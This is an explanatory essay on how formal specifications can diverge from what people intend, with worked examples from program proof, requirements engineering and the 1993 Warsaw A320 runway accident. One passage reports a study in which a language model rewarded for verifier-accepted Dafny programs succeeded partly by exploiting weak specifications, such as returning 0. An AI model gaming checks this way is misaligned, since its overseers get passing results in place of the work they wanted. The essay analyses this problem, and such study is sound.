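# The specification gap: how formal safety properties can miss what people intend, and how formalising a domain makes them shorter and easier to check

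## What a formal proof establishes and what it leaves open

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as a precise description requires. Testing compares a program's results on selected inputs with what people expected, whereas a proof covers every input the description allows, including ones nobody would think to test. Researchers have verified a compiler, cryptographic software and the kernel of an operating system (the core program that controls what all the others may do), but the work required kept the technique out of most of industry. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that, as of 2009, verifying the kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code.

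A formal proof shows that a system fits its description, which may still differ from what people wanted. *Intent* is what the people concerned want from a system, including in cases they have not yet thought about. A *formal property* is a statement in a logic with fixed meaning, which is true or false of a given model of the system. The *specification* is the set of formal properties that the system has to satisfy. A proof can close the *implementation gap*, which is the difference between the specification and what the system does. Even a flawless proof can leave a large *specification gap*, which is the difference between what people intend and the specification, including its assumptions about the world.

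### One small program, from wish to proof

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gives the example of someone who wants a program that splits a whole number into two factors, so that 14 gives 2 and 7. At this stage, the wish exists only in English and in that person's head.

The first job is to turn it into a formal property, and programmers usually write one as a pair of conditions. A precondition states what the program may take for granted about its input. A postcondition states what must hold of its output when it finishes. With C for the input and A and B for the answers, a natural first attempt is:

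```
precondition:   C is a whole number and C ≥ 1
postcondition:  A × B = C
```

English goes in and two lines of mathematics come out. No machine can certify this step, because one side of it is not mathematical.

The two conditions give no hint of how to find A and B, which is the program's business. Smith imagines a program that tries candidates in turn. It might look like this:

```
A := 1
while A does not divide C:
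    A := A + 1
B := C / A
```

A formal proof applies to a mathematical model of what the instructions do, not directly to the chip that runs them. The simplest model treats A, B and C as whole numbers of any size that change only when an instruction changes them. We build the model from the program text and an account of what the programming language means. It leaves out much about real machines, including the fixed width of their numbers and occasional hardware failures.

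The standard way to prove that a program has a property is to attach claims to chosen points in the program and show that each claim leads to the next. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces this method to small proofs by Alan Turing and John von Neumann, well before Robert Floyd gave it a general form in 1967. A loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop begins and stays true after every pass. Here 1 ≤ A ≤ C is enough. It holds at the start because A is 1 and C is at least 1. If A does not divide C, then A cannot equal C, so A is smaller than C and adding 1 keeps it within the bound. A grows with every pass and can never exceed C, so the loop must stop. When it stops, A divides C, so B is a whole number and A × B = C.

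Finally, a checker tests whether the chain of inferences proves the property from the definitions. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small piece of code called the kernel checks every inference. Automatic verifiers such as Dafny and Verus take a program annotated with conditions and invariants, work out which formulas must hold, and pass them to a solver that tries to prove them automatically.

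Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. It returns 1 and C for every C, because 1 divides everything and the loop ends before its first pass. The proof is correct, but the specification was meant to require factors other than 1 and, as Smith tells it, its author forgot to say so. Smith's repaired version adds A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, though he points out that a program returning −1 and −14 would also satisfy it. Ruling out negative numbers creates a problem Smith does not mention, because 13 then has no suitable factors and no program can meet the specification unless the precondition restricts C to numbers that have them.

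### Properties of systems that keep running

The proof showed that the factoring program's answer satisfies the postcondition if the program stops, and that the program does stop. Computer scientists call the first kind of claim a safety property (nothing bad ever happens) and the second a liveness property (something good eventually happens).

The distinction matters more for systems that run indefinitely, such as a traffic light controller. These have no final output for a postcondition to describe, so their properties concern the whole run. Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced for programs in 1977, can express such properties using the symbols □, which means "at every moment from now on", and ◇, which means "now or at some later moment".

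```
safety:    □ ¬(north_green ∧ east_green)
liveness:  □ (car_waiting_north → ◇ north_green)
```

The safety property is that the north and east lights are never green together. The liveness property is that whenever a car waits at the north light, that light eventually turns green. A controller that keeps every light red for ever satisfies the safety property, which is a good reason to specify the liveness property too. A single moment with both lights green refutes the safety property, but no finite wait refutes the liveness property, because the light could still change later. To prove a safety property of such a system, people generally look for an invariant again, this time in the broader sense of a statement that is true in every state the system can reach.

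### Three questions about a verified system

A formal proof can establish that a system meets its specification. It does not establish that the specification says what people wanted, or that the world assumptions are true. World assumptions are claims about the system's surroundings that the proof uses but does not establish. The proof also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for its conclusion to hold but that the proof does not check. The trusted base includes the proof checker, and also the step from program text to model unless someone has proved that step too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) state in *The proof is in the spec*, an article from the company Runtime Verification, that a machine-checked proof shows that a theorem follows from definitions and axioms, but not that the model matches the code or that the theorem is the one people needed.

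In Barry Boehm's phrasing, verification means checking that engineers are building the product right, and validation means checking that they are building the right product. A formal proof is the strictest kind of verification, but it helps with validation only indirectly. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call these proofs proofs of correctness, but granted that trying to write one forces people to spell out their model and brings many simple mistakes to light.

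The seL4 kernel is formally verified, but its team still tests it. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) describes asking his colleague Gerwin Klein what they test. They test code whose behaviour the proof assumes, kernel configurations that no proof covers, speed and timing, and how the kernel works with various libraries. They also test parts with complete proofs, as validation that the interface is the one they intended. The proof is still worthwhile, because Paulson reads the evidence as showing that people do not find bugs in the verified code itself.

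### The early critics

C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of program proof, held that pure deduction from a program's text could, in principle, reveal all the program's properties and every consequence of running it. Barwise quotes him in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 account of the dispute over program proof.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, thought program verification was bound to fail. Their main argument was that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere. Nobody would do that for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so nobody would come to trust it. They also predicted that a verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for a real-life program. seL4 shows that this prediction was wrong, and the complaint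 about unreadable proofs became much weaker once small programs could check them.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" makes two brief points that have held up better than its main argument. The first is that requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so the transition between them "must necessarily be informal". The second is that a proof that a program agrees with its specification has value only if people derived the two independently, which seldom happens because designers adjust each to fit the other after every failure. The paper also criticises real specifications, citing the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and operating system specifications, which could fill volumes that no one believed complete. By its account, even a programmer who got the message "VERIFIED" would not know whether the program was safe,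 or within what limits it worked.

Smith questioned the model behind the specification. On 5 October 1960 the radar at the American early-warning station in Thule, Greenland, detected the rising moon, and the station reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat dismissed the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith saw no reason to think a proof would have prevented the alarm, because the designers had not thought of the moon, and a specification written in terms of their model would have omitted it too. He pictured the model as standing between the program and the world. Logic has a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but he wrote that there was no theory of how models relate to the world. Simulations could not make up for this, in his view, because they run on the same models. He wanted computer scientists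 to speak of "relative consistency" between two formal objects instead of "correctness".

He also asked whose intention a program should satisfy, a question that is easy to overlook when people talk about "intent". For example, the people might want peace, the President might take that to mean a strong defence, and after several more translations a technician might write code that responds to the difference between two volts and four.

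The philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping claim in his 1988 article "Program Verification: The Very Idea", that a mathematical guarantee of how a program will perform is impossible in principle. He reasoned that people can prove things conclusively about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical, causal system, and knowledge of physical systems is always uncertain. The article drew angry letters. According to Barwise, one of the calmer replies was that the same reasoning would rule out physical science. Barwise himself accepted the distinction between a model and the thing modelled, and faulted the verifiers for blurring it, but he was not especially worried, because mathematical models of computers are rather better than most models in applied mathematics. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who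 claims that proof makes testing unnecessary.

Fetzer (1990), summing up the debate in an online post, distinguished the view that proofs give an "absolute, conclusive guarantee" of performance from the view that they give relative, inconclusive evidence. Many of his opponents denied ever having promised the guarantee, so this distinction leaves little to dispute. His objection is also narrower than Smith's, because it concerns only whether the physical machine behaves like its model. A machine that never failed would fully answer it, but could still factor 14 into 1 and 14 if its specification allowed that.

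### Why the question presses now

For decades, the cost of formal proofs limited their use outside research. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs was lower than the cost of proving them absent, and that perhaps a few hundred people in the world (his own "wild guess") knew how to write such proofs. Language models have begun to change that. They may produce invalid proof steps, but this does little harm because the checker rejects them and the model tries again. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes start-ups that aim to take hours or days to verify software that would take experts years. According to Inc. Russia, one AI tool completed a verification of the Signal messaging protocol in half a day for under $500, where an earlier effort had taken three specialists five months. That report is second-hand, and one protocol is weak evidence about software in general,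 but it is clear enough that proofs are becoming cheaper and faster to produce.

The most extreme case comes from mathematics. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could read. A day later the non-profit organisation that develops Lean said it had run the checker and had full confidence in the result. In this case people at least knew beforehand which statement they wanted proved. Even so, Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, reports that people often ask whether the recent giant proofs really prove what their authors claim.

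Software is in a worse position because each new system needs a new statement. Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move from proving to specifying, and judged the risk of losing subtleties in translation "manageable". Less than a year later, Tolmach and Klaus wrote that the bottleneck had already moved. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before a proof can begin, somebody has to decide, among other things, whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations count as indivisible. A language model can make those choices and write the program and the proof, but then the independence De Millo and colleagues asked for is gone. Klein and June Andronick, who now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia's report that leaving specifications to AI may give developers a false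 sense of security.

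## How a true theorem can miss the intention

The factoring program returned 1 and 14 because its specification accepted an answer that nobody wanted. To describe such mistakes, let J be the set of input-output pairs that the people concerned would accept, and A the set that the specification accepts. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well language models write specifications, defines acceptance as a conditional: if the input satisfies the precondition, the output must satisfy the postcondition.

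```
A = { (input, output) :  precondition(input) → postcondition(input, output) }
```

A proof shows that every pair the program can produce is in A, but people want every pair to be in J. A specification is too weak when A contains pairs outside J, because a program can pass verification and give answers that people would reject. It is too strict when J contains pairs outside A, because a program that people would be happy with can fail verification.

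Because of the arrow in the definition, A contains every pair whose input does not satisfy the precondition, whatever the output. Adding a condition to the precondition therefore weakens the specification, whereas adding one to the postcondition makes it stricter.

A specification can be too strict and too weak at once. Suppose people want a list of numbers sorted from smallest to largest, and the specification requires only that each number in the output be smaller than the one after it. For the input 2, 2, they want the output 2, 2, but the specification rejects it because 2 is not smaller than itself. It accepts 5, 9, even though neither number is in the input. A program proved to meet this specification will therefore return a wrong answer for 2, 2, if it returns one at all.

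People tend to notice when a specification is too strict, because someone writes a sensible program and cannot prove that it meets the specification. A specification whose only fault is that it is too weak is easier to miss, because it doesn't block the proof and usually makes it easier.

### Sorting a list

Sorting shows how much a familiar word can leave out. Call the input list s and the output list r, and write |r| for the length of r and ∀ for "for every". A first attempt requires only that the output be in order:

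```
ordered:      ∀ i, j:  0 ≤ i < j < |r|  →  r[i] ≤ r[j]
```

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no number in the output be larger than one that comes after it. A list with fewer than two numbers satisfies this condition because it has no pair to compare. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, or always returns the single number 7, is therefore provably correct under this specification.

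The output also has to contain the right numbers. Requiring it to have the same length as the input is not enough, because 0, 0, 0 would then be an acceptable result for 2, 1, 2. Requiring every number in one list to appear in the other is not enough either, because that allows 1, 2. The condition has to count how often each number occurs:

```
rearranged:   ∀ x:  count(x, r) = count(x, s)
```

*Insertion Sort*, a teaching chapter for the proof assistant Coq, has students prove these two halves as separate theorems and then combine them. Together, the halves allow exactly one output for each input list of whole numbers. If people want the numbers in ascending order and care about nothing else, A and J are now the same set.

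They come apart again when the items are records. Suppose an airline has an alphabetical list of passengers, with Ann in boarding group 2, Ben in group 1 and Cai in group 2, and sorts it by group. Both "Ben, Ann, Cai" and "Ben, Cai, Ann" are rearrangements in the right order of groups. An airline that expects each group to stay alphabetical will accept only "Ben, Ann, Cai". Programmers call a sort stable if it leaves records with equal keys in their original order. Write key(x) for the value the sort compares, here the boarding group, and select(k, r) for the records in r with key k, in the order they appear there. The specification becomes:

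```
ordered:      ∀ i, j:  0 ≤ i < j < |r|  →  key(r[i]) ≤ key(r[j])
stable:       ∀ k:  select(k, r) = select(k, s)
```

The counting condition is no longer necessary, because two lists that agree for every key must contain the same records the same number of times. But if the airline does not care about the order within a group, the stability condition makes the specification too strict. It would reject a good program for putting Cai before Ann. Logic alone cannot determine which specification is right, because that depends on what the airline wants.

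Other specifications fail in the same way as "the output is in order", by stating a property that wrong answers can share with the right one. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, examined Dafny specifications, some of which GPT-4 had written. One was for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every item in the result to be in both lists, and no item to appear twice. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, people would expect 4 and 5, but the specification also accepts 4 alone or an empty list. Human reviewers had given it their top label, "strong". Its author had written "if an item is in the result, it is in both lists" where the task needed "if and only if".

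In another of Lahiri's cases, the program had to compute the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but the specification required only a number at least as large as every difference. A million would satisfy that for most lists. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a program must return a shortest list from a collection. The specification fixed the length of the result but did not require it to come from the collection, so [9] was an acceptable result for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3].

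### Conditions that nothing meets

A specification can also be weak because its conditions contradict each other:

```
precondition:   n < 0  ∧  n > 10
postcondition:  result = n + 1
```

No number is both below 0 and above 10, so A contains every possible pair and any program passes, including one that always returns 0. The contradiction is obvious when the two conditions are on adjacent lines, but in a long specification they may be pages apart or hidden inside definitions. Any program also passes if every output satisfies the postcondition.

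A property is *vacuous* if it holds only because nothing ever meets its conditions. The precondition above is impossible for any program, but a property can also be vacuous because of the particular model that people are checking. The standard example concerns a system that should eventually grant every request:

```
□ (request → ◇ grant)
```

This property is true in a model where nobody ever makes a request, even if the system has no way of granting one. For a system that keeps running, J and A contain whole runs instead of input and output pairs, and A contains every run without requests.

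Ilan Beer and colleagues proposed the first formal definition of vacuity, which Ball and Kupferman explain in *Vacuity in Testing*. A property passes vacuously if it has a part that does not affect the result, meaning that the model still satisfies the property whatever replaces that part. Here, replacing "eventually grant" with "false", the hardest replacement to satisfy, gives □ (request → false). This new property means that no request ever occurs, and the model still satisfies it.

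Beer's team reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. Every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment. So a property may pass vacuously even when it is what people wanted. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives a version of the example in which the requests come from the environment. If a modeller leaves those requests out, a sensible property passes vacuously.

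Tools can find many vacuous passes automatically. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes this check as standard in commercial model checkers, which test whether a model satisfies a temporal property. It adds that nothing comparable exists for the hand-written checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task, where the same fault goes unnoticed. For example, a test suite with no tests reports no failures.

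### Missing conditions and misleading names

A missing input condition left the repaired factoring specification with no solution for 13, which people would soon discover. The omission is harder to notice when the specification still has a solution for every input. Here is one for withdrawing money from an account:

```
precondition:   amount ≤ balance
postcondition:  new_balance = balance − amount
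```

A program that subtracts the amount from the balance satisfies this. But a customer with 50 in the account can withdraw −100, since −100 is no more than 50, and end up with 150. Adding amount > 0 to the precondition weakens the specification, because A then pairs a withdrawal of −100 with every possible new balance, including 150. The program can still accept the withdrawal, so the added condition helps only if something else guarantees that no such request reaches the program. Otherwise the specification has to describe the refusal, for example by requiring the balance to stay the same whenever the amount is zero or less.

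Definitions can mislead even when every line that uses them looks right. Suppose a program has to return a prime number that divides its input, and the specification defines "prime" for positive whole numbers like this:

```
prime(n)  :=  ∀ d:  d divides n  →  (d = 1 ∨ d = n)
```

This definition is close to what many people remember from school, but it makes 1 prime, so the program can return 1 every time. Someone who reads only the postcondition, "prime(result) and result divides n", will probably think it is fine because they assume "prime" has its ordinary meaning. The proof uses only the definition, so it would still be valid if the predicate were renamed "blue".

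### Properties that nobody stated

A reviewer could point to each of the mistakes so far on the page, but a missing property is harder to notice. The course notes *Sorting algorithms* explain that proving a sort "functionally correct" means proving a relation between its input and its output, leaving aside how much time and memory it uses. A program that tries every rearrangement of a list until it finds one in order meets the sorting specification for numbers. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. No choice of input and output pairs can rule this program out, because a pair does not record how long the answer took. People who care about speed need a description of behaviour that includes running time before they can state what they want.

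The WPA2 standard for Wi-Fi security is a real example. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a secret key, which it then uses to encrypt its traffic. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes earlier proofs about each part. A 2005 proof showed that, under various assumptions, the exchange produces a strong secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure provided that it never repeats a nonce, a number meant to be used only once with a given key. In 2017 researchers published an attack that makes a device reinstall a key it is already using, which resets the nonces so that they repeat. The theorems were still true, but they covered the exchange and the encryption separately and left out a property that involves both, which is that a device must never install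 the same key twice.

Ball and Kupferman think that if a behaviour is missing from the specification, the designer probably overlooked it too, since the designer often writes the specification. If so, the code for that behaviour is more likely than the rest to contain mistakes, because nobody thought about it carefully. This gives some support to De Millo and colleagues' demand that people derive the program and its specification independently.

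### Wishes with more than one meaning

The examples so far assume that J is a definite set and that somebody failed to describe it. Often the request itself has more than one meaning. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, takes the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. It could also mean removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Leaving aside the order of the results, the two readings are easy to tell apart in logic:

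```
keep one copy:      ∀ x:  count(x, r) = (1 if count(x, s) ≥ 1, otherwise 0)
remove repeated:    ∀ x:  count(x, r) = (1 if count(x, s) = 1, otherwise 0)
```

"Remove the duplicates from a list" can mean removing every number that appears more than once or keeping one copy of each. Both readings are clear, and a simple program can satisfy either. Lahiri (2024) found this confusion in a real dataset, where the task was to remove every repeated number but GPT-4 wrote a specification for keeping one copy.

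Lahiri offers a postcondition to settle the matter in favour of removing every copy of a repeated number. It requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input to be in the result. This rules out 1, 2, 3, 4. But it accepts 1, 1, 3, 4, which contains a duplicate, because it doesn't limit how often a number can appear in the result. The mistake is easy to make, and the code Lahiri had in mind would presumably never produce such a list.

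People may not know which reading they want until someone asks. In another of Lahiri's examples, a user requests the shared elements of two lists, and a tool then prompts the user to say whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. The user says no, so the result should contain each shared number once. The user may have already had that in mind, or may never have thought about lists with repeated numbers and decided only when asked. In the second case, J had no definite boundary for such lists before the question. The tool allows for this by offering "Undef" as an answer alongside "Yes" and "No".

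A formal specification has no such middle category, since every pair is either in A or outside it. Whoever writes one makes a choice about repeated numbers, whether or not they notice, and later readers may assume that an accidental choice was deliberate.

### Why the checker cannot report these mistakes

A proof checker works from definitions, a statement and a proof, and none of these contains J. Suppose two people ask for a program that removes duplicates. One wants to keep a single copy of each number, and the other wants to remove every number that appears more than once. If both receive the same program, specification and proof, the checker must return the same result for both, although the specification is right for only one of them. A better checker would not help, because it would have the same inputs. Lahiri likewise concludes that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches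 what the user intended.

A checker can sometimes prove that nothing satisfies a theorem's conditions, but it should not reject every such theorem. Mathematicians use impossible hypotheses when they argue by contradiction, and a programmer may want to prove that some branch of the code can never run. The checker can warn that the conditions are impossible, but a person still has to decide whether that was intended.

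This limit matters more when an automatic system searches for programs that pass. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a language model by rewarding it for Dafny programs that the verifier accepted. Its average reward on problems held back from training rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan read a sample of the programs and found that some of the success came from weak specifications. One task, called Cowbell Packing, required only that the result be at least 0, so the verifier correctly accepted a program that returned 0. A human programmer who knows what the task is for will usually write a program in J even if A is much larger. When a system is rewarded for any program in A, the reward does nothing to keep it inside J, and the shortest programs in A may well lie outside J.

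### Opposite meanings of "sound" and "complete"

Researchers often call a specification "sound" or "complete", but they disagree on which word means what. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Wang and colleagues use the two words the other way round. A specification that accepts answers nobody wants is therefore incomplete in Lahiri's terms and unsound in theirs. Lahiri describes the shared-elements specification, which accepts an empty list, as sound but incomplete, while Wang and colleagues describe the shortest-list specification, which accepts [9], as complete but unsound.

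Both usages are consistent with the terms' meaning in logic, where a system of proof is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves everything that is true. If we think of a postcondition as a statement about correct behaviour, it is sound when it is true of all such behaviour, which is Lahiri's usage. If we think of a specification as a procedure that labels pairs "correct", it is sound when it never applies the label wrongly, which is the usage of Wang and colleagues. A reader who sees that some percentage of specifications are "sound" therefore has to find out which of these the researchers measured. The terms "too weak" and "too strict" avoid this ambiguity.

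## How assumptions about the world connect a specification to a requirement

The specifications for sorting a list or removing duplicates describe only a program's inputs and outputs, which are nearly all that matters to people for those tasks. But most software exists to change something outside the computer. *Engineering and Software Engineering* gives the example of a radiotherapy system, which people have to judge by whether patients receive the right dose in the right place. They cannot find that out from the software alone, because drawing any conclusion about doses from a proof about the software also requires facts about beams, patients and equipment.

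Michael Jackson, a software engineer, and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist, worked out how such facts fit into the argument. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood these questions better. Their main papers are Jackson's "The World and the Machine" (1995) and their joint "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Students still learn the vocabulary. For example, the *Terminology* page for a University of Waterloo course takes its definitions from the 1997 paper.

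### The machine and its environment

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine from the environment. The machine is a computer running the software that developers will write. The environment is the part of the world that the machine interacts with, and where people observe and judge the machine's effects. For a lift controller, it includes the shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers. The boundary between machine and environment depends on the job. For people writing an operating system kernel, the environment is the rest of the same computer and the programs that run on it.

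The machine and the environment have some events and states in common, which Jackson calls shared phenomena. The controller switching on the lift motor is a single event in both, and a sensor in the shaft shares one state with a bit in the computer's memory. But the position of the lift car and the departure of a passenger who has waited too long belong to the environment alone. Customers mostly care about phenomena like these, which the machine can neither sense nor control directly.

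Jackson therefore distinguishes three kinds of statement. A *requirement*, R, is a condition on the environment that people want the machine to bring about. The world assumptions, W, describe how the environment behaves regardless of what the machine does. The specification, S, is a condition on the shared phenomena alone, so a programmer can meet it without knowing anything else about the environment. (Jackson writes E where later papers write W.) They should be related like this:

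```
W, S ⊢ R
```

The symbol ⊢ means that R can be derived from W and S. Jackson asks for a derivation because the conditional "if W and S, then R" might be true only because of an unwritten fact about the environment. A derivation can use only what is written down, so a missing assumption shows up as a step that cannot be justified.

Jackson gives enough numbers about his lift to work through a small case. Suppose the requirement is that a car going up to floor 2 stops within half an inch of it. The machine cannot sense the car's position, but it can use these facts:

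```
W1:  motor switched on with polarity up  →  car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds
W2:  up-sensor on  ↔  car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 above it
W3:  motor switched off while car rises  →  car stops after 8 more inches

S:   set polarity to up; switch motor on;
     when the up-sensor at floor 2 comes on, switch motor off at once
```

The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The machine then cuts the motor, and the car travels another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch short, which satisfies R. If the brakes wear until the car travels 9 inches, it will stop three-quarters of an inch too high, even though the machine still does what S requires.

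Some requirements have no specification that would satisfy them. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a floor request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program could do this unless the customer changed the equipment.

### Where the specification gap lies

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a textbook chapter that follows Jackson closely, lists four conditions for a system to serve its purpose. The first two are that the program satisfies the specification S, and that the requirement R follows from S and the assumptions about the world W. Easterbrook calls checking these verification, and thinks software could in principle do it if people wrote everything down precisely enough. The other two are that R captures what people need and that W is true. He calls checking these validation,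 and considers it always subjective.

Proof can address part of the specification gap. After proving that its program satisfies the specification S, a team can also prove that S and the assumptions W together imply the requirement R. People still have to compare R with what they intend and W with the facts, and the two jobs often suit different people. Passengers and building managers can judge R for a lift, but they are unlikely to know how far the car travels after the motor stops. Anyone with a tape measure can check that distance, so calling W subjective seems too strong, though deciding which facts belong in W takes more judgement.

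A requirement can be about the world and still be the wrong one. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde discusses a car that releases its handbrake automatically. The requirement is that the brake comes off when the engine speeds up. Drivers presumably want it to come off when they are ready to drive away, but the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts. A controller that meets this requirement could therefore release the brake of a parked car on a hot day. It would be safer to state R in terms of what the driver wants and to put "the engine speeds up only when the driver wants to leave" into W, where someone who knows about cars might read it and object.

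### Reverse thrust on a runway

After landing, an airliner can slow down by directing part of its engines' thrust forwards, which is called reverse thrust. Doing this in flight is very dangerous, so the control software has to prevent it. Easterbrook describes an example of Jackson's in which the requirement is that reverse thrust is available when, and only when, the aircraft is moving on the runway. The software cannot sense this directly, but it can use sensors that send pulses when the wheels turn.

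```
R:   reverse_available  ↔  moving_on_runway

S:   reverse_available  ↔  wheel_pulses

W1:  wheel_pulses       ↔  wheels_turning
W2:  wheels_turning     ↔  moving_on_runway
```

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when". S makes reverse thrust available exactly when pulses arrive. By W1, pulses arrive exactly when the wheels turn, and by W2, the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Together, these give R. The derivation is valid, and a proof assistant would accept it.

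On a wet runway, though, an aircraft can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without its wheels turning. W2 is then false, because the aircraft is still moving on the runway. No pulses arrive, so software that satisfies S keeps reverse thrust unavailable when the pilot badly needs it. The derivation is still valid, because it established only that R holds wherever W and S do. Easterbrook doubts that anyone can think of every exception in advance. As an example, he suggests that mice might stow away in the wheel compartments and exercise on the wheels during the flight.

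The double arrow in R combines two requirements that it helps to separate:

```
never in the air:       reverse_available  →  moving_on_runway
always on the runway:   moving_on_runway   →  reverse_available
```

Aquaplaning breaks only "always on the runway". Deriving "never in the air" requires only half of each assumption, namely that pulses arrive only if the wheels are turning, and that the wheels turn only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. The mice would break that half, as would wheels still spinning just after take-off, which are more likely. Separating the two directions of each assumption lets a designer see which exceptions could cause a disaster in flight and which could make a landing too long.

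### What happened in Warsaw

Easterbrook connects the example to Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The official account, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), differs from the textbook version in an important detail. The A320's thrust reversers did not depend on the wheels turning. Once the pilots had selected the reversers and the ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that help to slow the aircraft, the conditions for deploying them were:

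```
reversers:        both main shock absorbers compressed
ground spoilers:  both main shock absorbers compressed
                  ∨  wheel speed above 72 knots at both main landing gears
```

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg. The wheel brakes had a separate wheel-speed condition, which the report gives as 72 knots in one place and as 80% of a computed reference speed in another. The relevant assumption for the reversers was therefore that an aircraft on the runway has both shock absorbers compressed.

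Air traffic control had warned the crew of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and they came in faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. A storm front was crossing the airport, and by then the wind was behind them. They passed through 50 feet at about 159 knots, when the reference speed for the aircraft's estimated weight was 130. The report's reconstruction of the landing goes as follows:

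| Time (UTC) | Distance from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right landing gear touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | Pilot sets reverse thrust to full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left landing gear registers contact |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully deployed |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,783 m | Aircraft reaches the end of the runway at 72 knots |
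| 15:34:22 | 2,885 m | Aircraft hits an embankment |

The aircraft travelled along the runway for nine seconds, covering 755 metres, with its left shock absorber not compressed enough, because the wings were still carrying much of the weight at that speed and the aircraft had touched down leaning to the right. The systems did what their conditions required throughout. One pilot and one passenger died, out of the 70 people on board.

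Jackson's simplification gets the logic right, because the derivation has the same form whichever sensor appears in it. But it leaves out the spoilers' second way of detecting a landing, through the speed of the wheels, which also failed. According to an analysis from the University of Bielefeld, the light load on the landing gear and the flooded runway together made the tyres aquaplane, so they never reached the required speed. The same fast landing caused both checks to fail, although they look independent. Anyone who relies on a backup sensor is also assuming that it won't fail for the same reason as the main one, and that assumption belongs in W as well.

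Besides the braking logic, the investigators noted that the crew had switched off the weather radar, had not acted on a cockpit display showing more tailwind than the aircraft's limit, and had tried to brake when they should have taken off again for another attempt. At a normal landing speed, the assumption about the shock absorbers might well have held. Proving the software correct against these conditions would not have prevented the accident, but the conditions were not its only cause.

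### Assumptions that conflict with the specification

Like false assumptions, contradictory ones are a danger. If W and S cannot both be true, every R follows from them, just as any program satisfies a specification with an impossible precondition. *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter, Jackson and Zave, 2000) turns the earlier account into a more mathematical model. It adds the program and the platform that runs it, which together have to satisfy S, and conditions for W and S to be consistent.

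Looking for a single situation that satisfies both W and S is not enough. Suppose engineers fit the aircraft in Jackson's example with a mechanical lock that makes reverse thrust unavailable whenever the wheels turn, and someone adds this to the assumptions:

```
W3:  wheels_turning  →  ¬ reverse_available
```

If the wheels turn, S and W1 together imply that reverse thrust is available, while W3 implies that it is unavailable. So the wheels never turn, and by W2 the aircraft never moves on the runway. R is then true because both its sides are always false. A parked aircraft satisfies every line, so a tool that searches for a contradiction will not find one.

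But the environment controls the wheels, and they will turn when the aircraft lands, regardless of what anyone has derived. Gunter and colleagues require, roughly, that S permit the machine some response to anything the environment might do under W, and that W allow for every response S permits. In this example W leaves the environment free to turn the wheels, but W3 rules out the only response S permits, so the proof of R is vacuous.

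### When the environment is other software

Jackson's remark about kernels applies to most verified programs, because their immediate environment is mostly unverified code. The proofs about WPA2 encryption, for example, relied on assumptions about the part of the device that installs keys, and nobody had proved those assumptions.

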